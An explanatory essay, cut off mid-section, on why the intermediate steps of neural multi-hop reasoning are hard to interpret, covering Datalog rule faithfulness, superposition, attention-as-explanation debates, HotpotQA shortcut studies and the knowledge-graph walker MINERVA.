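# Why neural multi-hop reasoning is hard to read, and how far explicit rules help

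## What multi-hop reasoning is and what makes its steps hard to read

Multi-hop reasoning combines several facts to reach an answer that no single fact gives. *NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two sentences saying that Socrates was born in Athens and that Athens belongs to Greece. The first sentence is enough to answer "Athens" when asked where Socrates was born. The answer "Greece" requires both sentences and the general knowledge, stated in neither, that a person born in a city is also born in the country where the city lies. Each use of a fact to move from one item to the next is a hop. Athens is the bridge entity, where the hop from Socrates ends and the hop to Greece starts.

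Computers can make these hops with explicit rules, which leave a record that a person can follow, or inside a neural network, which usually leaves only lists of numbers.

### Facts, rules and vectors

In a logic database, a fact names a relation and the entities it links, as in born_in(Socrates, Athens) or located_in(Athens, Greece). A set of such facts forms a knowledge graph, where entities are points and each fact is an arrow labelled with its relation. Getting from Socrates to Greece means following two arrows.

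General knowledge takes the form of rules. In Datalog, a language of if-then rules common in database research, the rule about birthplaces is:

born_in(X, Z) ← born_in(X, Y) ∧ located_in(Y, Z)

The part before the arrow is the head and the part after it is the body. The letters are variables. Whenever some choice of entities turns every condition in the body into a known fact, the rule adds the head as a new fact. With Socrates for X, Athens for Y and Greece for Z, it derives born_in(Socrates, Greece). A program can apply its rules to their own output, so if the graph also places Greece in Europe, the same rule then derives that Socrates was born in Europe. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, point out two important properties of Datalog. One match of the body is enough, and further matches change nothing. Datalog is also monotonic, meaning that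 new facts never cancel an old conclusion.

Rules are hard to apply to text because the same relation can be worded in many ways. "Belongs to", "lies in" and "is a city of" may all express located_in, and someone has to convert the text into facts before any rule can apply. Weber and colleagues call that conversion brittle and error-prone. Neural networks avoid this conversion by learning a vector for each word or sentence and combining the vectors over a series of steps. The vector that a network passes from one step to the next is called its hidden state.

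The network learns by gradient descent. It produces an answer, and a formula called the loss measures how far that answer is from the correct one. The training program works out whether a small increase in each of the network's adjustable numbers would raise or lower the loss, then moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. This method requires every operation between question and answer to be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with its inputs. A choice of Athens over Sparta does not change smoothly, so designers often replace it with a weighted mixture of the two. The training data usually consist of questions and final answers, with no labels for the steps in between.

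Weber and colleagues objected in 2019 that the neural systems of the time reasoned "as a sequence of opaque differentiable operations", which made the intermediate steps very hard to interpret. They cited ten papers from 2015 to 2019. Several describe networks, including end-to-end memory networks, query-reduction networks and Weaver, that turn the question into a vector and repeatedly update it with information from the text. Recurrent entity networks, the Dynamic Memory Network and a system by Graves and colleagues instead have a memory that they rewrite as they read. Weber and colleagues call the last of these a Neural Turing Machine, but they cite the later paper by Graves and colleagues on hybrid computing. The rest use links between mentions of the same entity, a graph of entities, or a mix of coarse and fine readings of the text. The objection did not cover systems that learn to reason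 over knowledge graphs. Weber and colleagues also saw no obvious way to give any of the ten a rule that a user already knew to be true, and they offered NLProlog, which builds explicit proofs, as an alternative.

"Opaque" covers at least four separate difficulties, and a design that removes one of them can leave the other three in place.

### Blended states

In a system with one coordinate per entity, the state after the hop from Socrates might hold 0.6 for Athens and 0.4 for Sparta. The next hop multiplies that state by a table for located_in, which has a 1 wherever the relation holds and a 0 elsewhere. Tena Cucala and colleagues describe rule learners that work on tables of this kind. Athens and Sparta are both in Greece, so the weight on Greece becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Greece gets full weight even though the previous step was split between two cities, and a system with all its weight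 on Athens would have produced the same output.

If Syracuse replaces Sparta, the result is 0.6 for Greece and 0.4 for Italy, so the uncertainty at the intermediate step is visible in the answer. A confident answer is therefore evidence of a confident intermediate step only when the alternatives at that step lead to different answers. In real knowledge graphs they often lead to the same answer, since many cities share a country and many employees share an employer.

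In this toy system, the 0.6 and the 0.4 can at least be read directly. Most networks don't have a separate coordinate for each entity. They learn a vector for each one, and the state is a weighted sum of these vectors, so different mixtures can produce the same state. Suppose Athens is (1, 0), Sparta is (0, 1) and Thebes is (0.6, 0.4). The state (0.6, 0.4) could then be either Thebes or the undecided mixture of Athens and Sparta, and we can't tell which from the two numbers. Some of these collisions are unavoidable once there are at least two more entities than coordinates. Networks may routinely store more features than they have coordinates, which researchers call superposition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a hypothesis with a fair amount of support, but note that other mechanisms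 could produce some of the same evidence.

### Coordinates that can turn freely

A hidden state such as (1, 0) invites the guess that its first coordinate stands for something. It need not. Suppose the next step of the network computes 2 times the first coordinate plus 3 times the second, which gives 2. Now rotate the state, so that (1, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.6), and rotate the weights of the next step in the same way, so that (2, 3) becomes (−0.2, 3.6). The result is −0.2 × 0.8 + 3.6 × 0.6 = 2, as before. In general, if x is the state, W the next linear map and Q a rotation, then

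(WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx

for every x, because QᵀQ is the identity. The two networks agree on every input. Yet a researcher who had labelled the first coordinate "Athens" in the original network would find Athens spread over both coordinates in the rotated one.

This also applies beyond small examples. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar blocks. *QuaRot* (2024) builds on a theorem that rotating the vectors passed between the blocks, along with the weights around them, leaves the output unchanged. It uses these rotations to make models easier to run with 4-bit numbers.

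Certain operations limit this freedom to rotate the vector. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the algebra for a block of the form F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is a nonlinear function. The input weights W_in cancel the rotation before σ, and the output weights W_out restore it afterwards. In general, the rotation cannot pass through σ. For example, a common choice of σ sets negative coordinates to zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but a quarter turn of the same vector gives (1, 1), which σ leaves unchanged. Nor can the rotation generally pass through LayerNorm, a rescaling step in many transformers, because LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats the direction in which they are all equal differently from the others.

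*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis "privileged" when the model's design makes individual coordinates special. The neurons inside a transformer's blocks have a privileged basis, unlike the running state between the blocks. Even so, a single neuron often has no clear meaning.

The algebra shows that the coordinates between blocks could be arbitrary, but training may not leave them that way. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), a privileged basis emerges there in practice, and the usual explanation is Adam, a popular version of gradient descent whose updates depend on the choice of axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) rotated the early layers of trained networks, froze them, retrained the rest, and concluded that the directions of individual neurons do matter. So a coordinate may mean something, but a reader has to check each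 case.

Systems with fixed symbols avoid the problem by construction, although the blending remains. If the designer assigns one coordinate to Athens and takes the tables of links directly from the data, that coordinate stands for Athens in every trained copy.

### Many routes into one number

Each component of a transformer reads the running state and adds its own output to it. Barez and colleagues write this out, leaving aside some rescaling, as

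h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), with k running from 1 to ℓ

Here h₀ is the vector for the input, and h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ. In layer k, Attn_k is the output of the attention module, which moves information between words, and MLP_k is the output of a module that transforms the information at each word. The model scores each candidate for the next word with a nearly linear function of the last state, so the score is also a sum, with one term per component.

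Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, traced these terms for prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) read "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others read "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, regardless of the building. If each group adds 1 to everything it favours, Italy ends with 2 while Rome and Spain have 1 each, so Italy wins although neither group singled it out. The real model had four such mechanisms, and most of them could not do the task alone. Some heads contributed even when their information was irrelevant. For example, one that extracts "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name did so on a prompt about his country.

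More recent work finds the same pattern for facts that change over time. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so a model asked for his team has to use the year in the prompt. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They blocked attention between chosen words over small groups of layers and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. The year reached the answer by two routes, one through the model's representation of the player and one directly from the year to the last word. For most queries, the model used both routes. Their contributions were additive, and the balance between them varied from query to query.

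These are all single-hop facts. The difficulty gets worse with two hops, because a computation that passes through Athens and a memorised link between Socrates and Greece can both contribute to the same score. If one supplies three quarters of the score and the other a quarter, "the model went through Athens" is neither true nor false. Rule learners on knowledge graphs can have a version of this problem too, because some of them count every match of a rule.

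### Training on answers alone

The blended state from before also shows why training does little to make the steps clearer. A common loss for the correct answer Greece is −log of the weight on Greece. With 0.6 on Athens and 0.4 on Sparta, the loss is −log(0.6 + 0.4) = 0, and it stays 0 for every other split between the two cities. Its slope with respect to the split is therefore zero, so gradient descent does not move any weight towards Athens. Only a different question, such as one about the city itself, could do that.

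A network can also skip the hops. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about which country became independent when the cold war began. A proper answer finds the year 1947 in one passage and uses it to pick out India in another. But if only one passage mentions a country gaining independence at some date, a model can return India without looking up the cold war. To measure how often models can do this, they ran each question twice, each time with one of the two necessary facts removed, and kept the answer with the higher confidence. A model that gets the question right this way cannot have connected the facts. XLNet, then a recent large language model, scored 71.9 on the HotpotQA benchmark, but by their estimate only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts, about the same as for a much simpler network.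 The figures are old, but the method still matters because it separates the score from the reasoning the score is supposed to measure. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) applies a similar criterion to models that answer from memory, counting a shortcut as possible whenever the model can answer correctly from only part of the question, for instance with the starting entity left out.

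Explicit rules do not solve this problem, at least when a neural network supplies the facts the rules apply to. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car with a fixed rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network decides from the camera image whether each condition holds, and training checks only whether the car stops when it should. The network can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, and the car will still stop every time it should. The explanation for a stop is then wrong, although the rule is explicit and the action correct. The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes, for example to let the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. Labels for the intermediate concepts would help, but they cost money, and most datasets have none.

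### When a rule set matches a model

Some rule learners come with a procedure that extracts Datalog rules from the trained network. Tena Cucala and colleagues give exact definitions for how well such rules match the network. For a dataset D, let T_M(D) be the facts that the model M predicts and T_R(D) the facts that the rule set R derives. Then:

- R is sound for M if T_R(D) ⊆ T_M(D) for every dataset D, so that the rules never derive a fact the model does not predict.
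- R is complete for M if T_R(D) ⊇ T_M(D) for every dataset D, so that the rules derive everything the model predicts.
- R is faithful to M if it is both sound and complete.

Suppose a model predicts a person's country of birth either from the city of birth or from the mother's nationality. A rule set containing only the city rule is sound for this model but incomplete. Adding a rule that people were born where they died, which the model does not follow, makes the set unsound. Soundness and completeness are judged against the model's predictions, not the facts, so if the model wrongly predicts countries of birth from mothers' nationalities, a faithful rule set has to make the same mistakes.

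The rules and the network must agree on every dataset, not just on a benchmark, since the next knowledge graph may contain a pattern that the benchmark lacks. Some networks cannot meet even half of this requirement. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) examined trained networks that pass messages along the labelled links of a graph, and found that no Datalog rule was sound for them, even on benchmarks built from monotonic rules. Monotonicity helps explain why this can happen. Once a Datalog rule fires, it keeps firing however many facts are added, so it cannot be sound for a network in which enough extra facts will always cancel the prediction.

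### Faithful to the outputs, faithful to the computation

The word "faithful" has another meaning in research on explanations, and the two are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it.

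They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Users' success at a task does not prove that the explanations are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would perform better, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's computation.

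A rule set that is faithful in the Datalog sense is guaranteed to match a program's outputs, but it need not match the program's computation. For example, one program might start at Socrates, move to Athens and then to Greece. Another might start at Greece, list everyone born in a Greek city, and check whether Socrates is on the list. The same birthplace rule is faithful to both programs because they derive the same facts from every dataset, but only the first program holds Athens by itself as an intermediate result.

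Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They did not defend this assumption, and there is now direct evidence against it. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The researchers also built a pair of networks whose inputs and outputs match exactly at a chosen delay, so no number of tests at that delay could tell them apart, but recordings from a single internal unit did so in about 17 trials.

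Rule sets are still useful for predicting what a model will output on new data. Prediction requires only that the rules match the model's outputs, so a proof that they match on every dataset is worth more for this purpose than a partial look at the mechanism. But people who present a rule as the path the model took have no comparable proof of that claim, and there is no agreed test for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers measure faithfulness by proxies that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions, and it describes the validation problem as open.

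### Probes and interventions

Researchers have to look inside the network for evidence about its computation, and most of that evidence comes from probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information, such as the name of the bridge entity, from a hidden state. In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state and check whether the output changes as predicted.

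If a probe recovers Athens from the state after the question about Socrates, the information is present. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show the network uses it, since the information may be left over from earlier processing, and a powerful enough probe can compute an answer that the state itself does not contain. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. For stronger evidence, researchers can intervene by replacing the part of the state that encodes Athens with the corresponding part from a question about somebody born in Rome. If the answer changes from Greece to Italy, the network was using that part of the state.

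A negative result is harder to interpret. If researchers erase Athens and the network still answers Greece, it may never have used the bridge entity, or another route into the same sum may have been enough to produce the answer. Positive results can also be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different circuits reproduced the behaviour of the same network, and several different algorithms fitted its internal states.

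## Reading the hops of a memory network from its attention weights

Weber and colleagues classed end-to-end memory networks as opaque, but these networks produce something that looks like a record of their hops. At each hop, the network computes an attention weight between 0 and 1 for every sentence of the text, and a researcher can print these weights beside the sentences. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) prints them for several short stories, and the largest weight moves from one relevant sentence to the next.

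### One hop in full

The network stores each sentence i as two vectors. It uses the first, m_i, to measure how well the sentence matches the current state, and the second, c_i, as the content it retrieves. In the simplest version, both are sums of learned word vectors, taken from two different tables. A third table turns the question into the starting state u. A hop then consists of four calculations:

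1. Take the inner product u·m_i for each sentence, by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. This is the sentence's score.
2. Turn the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, p_i = exp(u·m_i) / Σ_j exp(u·m_j). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. Add up the content vectors in proportion to the weights: o = Σ_i p_i c_i.
4. Add the result to the state, so that the next hop starts from u + o.

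After the last hop (the standard model has three), a matrix W turns the state into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Step 4 keeps the old state in the sum, so the question stays available at every hop. The network also adds a learned vector for each sentence's distance from the question. Without that vector, the network would have no information about whether Sam went to the kitchen before or after the bedroom.

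An earlier memory network selected the single best-matching sentence at each hop. This selection is not differentiable, so training also required labels for the correct sentences. With the softmax, training needs only questions and answers, but the state after a hop can blend several sentences.

### A two-hop question in numbers

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the network on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, generated the tasks with a simulation like a text adventure game, in which characters walk between places and pick things up. The simulation records where everything is, so it can supply the correct answer to each question and mark the sentences that support it. Each question in the second task needs two supporting sentences.

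In one sample, John is in the playground in the first sentence and picks up the football in the second. Bob goes to the kitchen in the third. The question is where the football is.

The first hop should lead from the football to John, the bridge entity, and the second from John to the playground. A real network learns its vectors, but here we set them by hand. The state has one coordinate for each person, place and object, plus one that the word "where" switches on. At the first hop, the matching vectors respond only to the football, and the content vectors contain the person in the sentence. At the second hop, the matching vectors respond to the person and to whether the sentence gives a place, and the content vectors contain the place. Each full match adds s to the score.

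With s = 5, the three sentences score 0, 5 and 0 at the first hop. Since e⁵ is about 148.4, the football sentence gets a weight of 148.4 / 150.4 = 0.987. The retrieved content is 0.993 John and 0.007 Bob, because the first two sentences both name John. At the second hop, the scores are 5 × (0.993 + 1) = 9.97 for the playground sentence, 5 × 0.993 = 4.97 for the football sentence and 5 × (0.007 + 1) = 5.03 for the kitchen sentence. The weight moves almost entirely to the playground. With s = 1, the same calculation gives much more diffuse weights:

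| Sentence | Hop 1, s = 5 | Hop 2, s = 5 | Hop 1, s = 1 | Hop 2, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John is in the playground. | 0.007 | 0.986 | 0.212 | 0.518 |
| John picked up the football. | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.576 | 0.191 |
| Bob went to the kitchen. | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.212 | 0.291 |

In the diffuse case, the state after the first hop is 0.788 John and 0.212 Bob, and the second hop retrieves 0.518 playground and 0.291 kitchen. If W multiplies these values by 20, the playground's lead grows from 0.227 to 4.54, which makes it more than 90 times as probable as the kitchen. So the network can give a confident answer even when a hop puts almost half its weight on the wrong sentences.

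In the examples that Sukhbaatar and colleagues printed, each hop mostly put its attention on a single sentence. In one story, John takes the milk and moves to the hallway, and the network has to say where the milk is. The first two hops put weights of 0.88 and 1.00 on the sentence where John takes the milk, and the third put 1.00 on his move to the hallway. The network used three hops for a two-hop question, so the number of hops in the design is not the number of reasoning steps. In another story, finding an animal's colour takes three sentences. The highest weight moved from "Greg is a frog" (0.76) to "Brian is a frog" (0.98) to "Brian is yellow" (1.00), which is how a person might reason.

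The researchers picked these examples, and most stories are longer than the football sample. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) reports an average of about 15.5 sentences per story in task 2 and about 52 in task 3, which needs three supporting sentences. Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept only the latest 50 sentences in memory, so some of the longer stories did not fit.

### Training with and without the supporting sentences

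The older, supervised network learned from the labels on the supporting sentences. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared it with several versions of their own network, which saw only questions and answers. With 1,000 training questions per task, the error rates in percent were:

| Network | Task 2 (two facts) | Task 3 (three facts) | Mean of 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one sentence chosen per hop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
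| Unsupervised, one hop | 62.0 | 76.9 | 25.8 |
| Unsupervised, two hops | 15.6 | 31.6 | 15.6 |
| Unsupervised, three hops | 14.0 | 33.1 | 13.3 |
| Unsupervised, three hops, with noise added to the sentence positions | 11.4 | 21.9 | 12.4 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network without a separate memory) | 80.0 | 80.0 | 51.3 |

The supervised network also matched sentences in a more elaborate way, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the labels clearly helped most on the tasks that chain facts together. More data made up for much of the lack of labels. With 10,000 questions per task, a larger unsupervised network had error rates of 0.3% on task 2 and 2.1% on task 3. Its mean error was 4.2%, close to the supervised network's 3.2%. Weston and colleagues considered such labels stronger supervision than is typically realistic.

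Comparing the one-hop and two-hop networks gives better evidence for hops than the printed attention weights do. On task 2, the one-hop network's error was 62.0% with both 1,000 and 10,000 questions, while the two-hop network's fell from 15.6% to 1.3%. The second hop therefore does something that a single read of the memory cannot, though the comparison doesn't show what passes from one hop to the next.

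Other neural designs soon caught up. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) reports a network that solved all 20 tasks (at most 5% error on each) with 10,000 examples per task. Systems that use explicit rules have done worse on the chained questions. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) describes a system that combines a language model with learned logic rules. It solved the task with one supporting fact but not tasks 2 and 3, partly because there were too many candidate rules to search.

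### Whether the weights explain the answer

In the football story, suppose we swap the first-hop weights of the first two sentences, so that "John is in the playground" gets 0.987 and the football sentence gets 0.007. Both sentences have the same content vector, John, so the first hop retrieves the same thing as before, and the second hop and the answer don't change. But anyone looking at the weights would now conclude that the network used the playground sentence in both hops and ignored the football sentence.

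Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, looked for such cases in trained networks. Most of their experiments used a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention step then combines these states. They ran the network on text classification, sentence comparison and question answering, including the first three bAbI tasks.

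They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures order the words identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation with the gradient was below 0.5 on every dataset. On bAbI task 2, the average correlation was 0.17 with the gradient and 0.11 with deletion.

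Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. They also searched for the most different weights that would keep the output nearly the same, within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network gave the review a 0.01 chance of being positive either way. In a bAbI story where John and Sandra both travel to the garden, the question is where Sandra is, and different weights changed the output by only 0.003. There were exceptions, notably hospital records of patients with diabetes. A few words in these records are strong evidence, and moving the weight away from them did change the prediction.

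Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained network had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for alternatives for each text individually. In the football story, the swapped weights would require a first hop that matches the word "football" to a sentence that doesn't contain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people offer attention as an explanation, and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. A classifier that combines the weights of 179 words (the average length of the film reviews) into a single yes or no can reach that answer in many ways.

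They ran four tests of their own, all on classification with two possible labels:

- They gave every word the same weight. On news articles, the F1 score (1 is perfect) barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they concluded, and dropped the two news datasets. On diabetes records the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the network from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For short film-review sentences the weights were fairly stable. For patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable.
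- They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the LSTM's weights.
- They trained an entire second network to make the same predictions with different weights. It managed this on all four remaining datasets, with average differences above 0.4 on a scale that ends at 0.69. These differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace's for a given change in the output.

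They then gave an adversarial network's weights to the simpler network. On film reviews, its score dropped to 0.700, well below its score with equal weights, although the adversarial network itself still scored 0.905. But on anaemia records, the adversarial weights worked as well as the originals.

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that a network can reach the same predictions with quite different weights, so the weights alone do not determine the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, but they add that ordinary training produces weights that contain information about which words matter, and that most of the substitute weights lack it. The trained weights are therefore useful evidence, but this does not show that they describe how the network computes its answer.

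Neither side tested a memory network with several hops, but one of Jain and Wallace's results suggests that such a network might do better. They suspected that the LSTM was the problem, because its hidden state for one word can contain information from all the others, so a weight on "garden" is not really a weight on that word. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that handles each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on bAbI task 2 rose from 0.17 to 0.84. A memory network also encodes each sentence separately, so each weight does refer to its own sentence. But neither correlation comes from a network that had learned to chain two facts, since the LSTM answered only 48% of the task 2 questions correctly and the simpler layer did markedly worse on question answering. The swap in the football story also works even though the toy network encodes its sentences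 separately.

A third paper from the same year, Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), took a position between the other two. It changed the attention weights of trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important a part of the input is, but is not a fail-safe indicator. Researchers still use attention to indicate importance, and sometimes they check the result. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the most heavily weighted sentences of a legal case as an explanation, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes. In newer language models, attention can be nearly the same whether the model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model told not to use a certain word. The average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model broke the rule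 and 0.012 when it obeyed, and the attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

### Questions that one hop can answer

In bAbI, a network with one hop fails on most two-hop questions. Questions about real documents are much easier than these to answer correctly without hopping. The best-studied collection, *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), has 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers saw paragraphs from two articles and wrote questions meant to require both. The dataset marks the supporting sentences so that systems can learn to explain their answers. In its "distractor" setting, a system receives ten paragraphs, of which two contain the intended evidence and eight are meant to mislead it.

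Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that cannot hop between paragraphs. It runs BERT, an early transformer language model, on each paragraph separately and returns the answer from the paragraph that seems most likely to contain one. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 67.08 out of 100, compared with 69.76 for the best system on the leaderboard. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve protects. The intended route goes from the reserve to the bonobo and then to "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can find the answer without linking the reserve to the bonobo.

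People can do this too. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.06 without one of the two that were supposed to be necessary. Min and colleagues also sorted 100 such questions by hand:

- 27 needed both hops.
- 35 had distractors that were too weak, as with the bonobo.
- 26 contained redundant information, so that part of the question was enough.
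- 8 needed only one hop to begin with.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

When the researchers chose distractor paragraphs likely to mislead their one-hop system, its score fell to 46.84, but after retraining on such paragraphs it recovered to 60.10. Questions that compare two things were a better test of multi-hop reasoning. On those that clearly needed both facts, such as which of two writers was born first, the system was close to chance.

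These results show that the questions allow shortcuts, but a system might still combine paragraphs to answer them. Two later studies tried to find out whether systems do this.

#### Asking for each hop separately

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, split 1,000 HotpotQA questions into their two hops and had a person check each split. One question is what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The first sub-question is which film this was (*End of Days*), and the second is what year the band performed the promo for *End of Days*. One system correctly answered the full question with 1999 but named *True Lies* as the film. Tang and colleagues suspect that it just found the year next to the band's name.

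Three leading systems got at least one sub-question wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of the full questions they answered correctly. Many of those errors were differences in wording, such as "City of Angels" with and without "(film)", but with a more lenient comparison the range was still about 38% to 49%. The most common pattern was a wrong answer to the first sub-question and a right answer to the second, as we would expect from a system that skips the first hop.

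Part of the failure may instead come from the unfamiliar style of the sub-questions. One system's F1 score fell from 71.96 on the full questions to 60.83 on the second sub-questions, although the second sub-question has the same answer as the full question and should be easier because it already names the bridge entity. Answering both sub-questions correctly is also weaker evidence of multi-hop reasoning than Tang and colleagues suggest, since a system that can do so may still take a shortcut on the full question.

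#### Separating the facts

The test by Trivedi and colleagues removes necessary facts, as in the earlier cold-war example, so it needs no new questions. Let C be the set of paragraphs and F the supporting facts among them. For each way of splitting F into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂, the system answers once from C without F₁ and once from C without F₂. Its reasoning counts as disconnected if the more confident of these two answers is correct for at least one split. Two facts can be split in one way, and three facts in three ways.

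The researchers checked the test on a system that handles only one paragraph at a time and found, as expected, that nearly all of its score came from disconnected reasoning. They also measured how often XLNet, the language model whose answers depended so little on connecting facts, got both the answer and the supporting paragraphs right. XLNet beat an older baseline by 14 points, but only 3 of those points came from connecting facts.

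Labels on supporting sentences do not ensure that a model connects them. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to find the supporting facts without ever showing it all of them together, then combined its separate results. It reached an F1 score of 91.2 for paragraphs and 75.7 for sentences. A system can thus identify the right evidence without using one piece to find the other. Likewise, attention weights may fall exactly on the two supporting sentences even if the model made no hop between them.

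The test can also be too strict. A model that learned in training when the cold war began does not need the paragraph about it. It may correctly connect that date to India's independence, and the test will still count its reasoning as disconnected. This problem is likely to be larger for current language models, which retain far more facts from training.

Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a way to make the questions harder to answer by a shortcut. They present each question three times, once with all the evidence and twice with a fact missing, and the system gets credit only if it identifies which version is complete. A system that takes the shortcut to India would not detect that the cold-war paragraph is missing. With this change, the answer score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

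#### Later work on document questions

Later researchers tried to change the systems as well as the questions. The training method in *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) reduced disconnected reasoning on HotpotQA, by Trivedi and colleagues' measure, while keeping a strong score on the original questions. It worked with several model designs, including XLNet.

Researchers still use HotpotQA, sometimes without taking these findings into account. *KGCaRe* (2026) evaluates a system on 500 questions from the development set and describes every question in that set as hard and multi-hop. Min and colleagues drew their sample of 100 from the same set. A high score on it is still weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning unless researchers also test for shortcuts.

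Some newer systems write down their hops. *Zero-Shot Multi-Hop Question Answering via Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Large Language Models* (2024) has a language model break a question into sub-questions and answer each using a search tool. To find out which of two films has the director who was born first, the model starts by asking who directed one of them and records the name. A person can check that name against the source, which they can't do with an attention weight. This check doesn't show whether the final answer depends on the name, but researchers can test that by changing the name and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

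## MINERVA and the visible path through a knowledge graph

Every hop on a knowledge graph follows a stored link, so a system can leave a record of its hops without writing any text. MINERVA starts at one entity and follows one link per step until it stops at an entity, which it gives as the answer. Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced it in *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (2017) and wrote that its paths "automatically form an interpretable provenance for its predictions". Anyone can read these paths, but many are poor reasons for the answer.

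### How MINERVA walks

A query names an entity and a relation and leaves the other end open, as in (Socrates, native_country, ?). The graph lacks this fact, so the program has to reach the answer by other links. At each step, the network receives the current entity, the starting entity and the query relation, but not the answer. A step goes as follows:

1. A recurrent network (an LSTM) updates its hidden state: h_t = LSTM(h_{t−1}, [a_{t−1}; o_t]). Here a_{t−1} is the vector for the relation just followed, and o_t is the vector for the entity just reached.
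2. The program lists the links that leave the current entity. It represents each by the vector for its relation joined to the vector for the entity at its far end, and stacks these as the rows of a matrix A_t.
3. The network gives each link a probability, d_t = softmax(A_t W₂ ReLU(W₁[h_t; o_t; r_q])), where r_q is the vector for the query relation and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.
4. The program draws one link according to these probabilities and moves along it.

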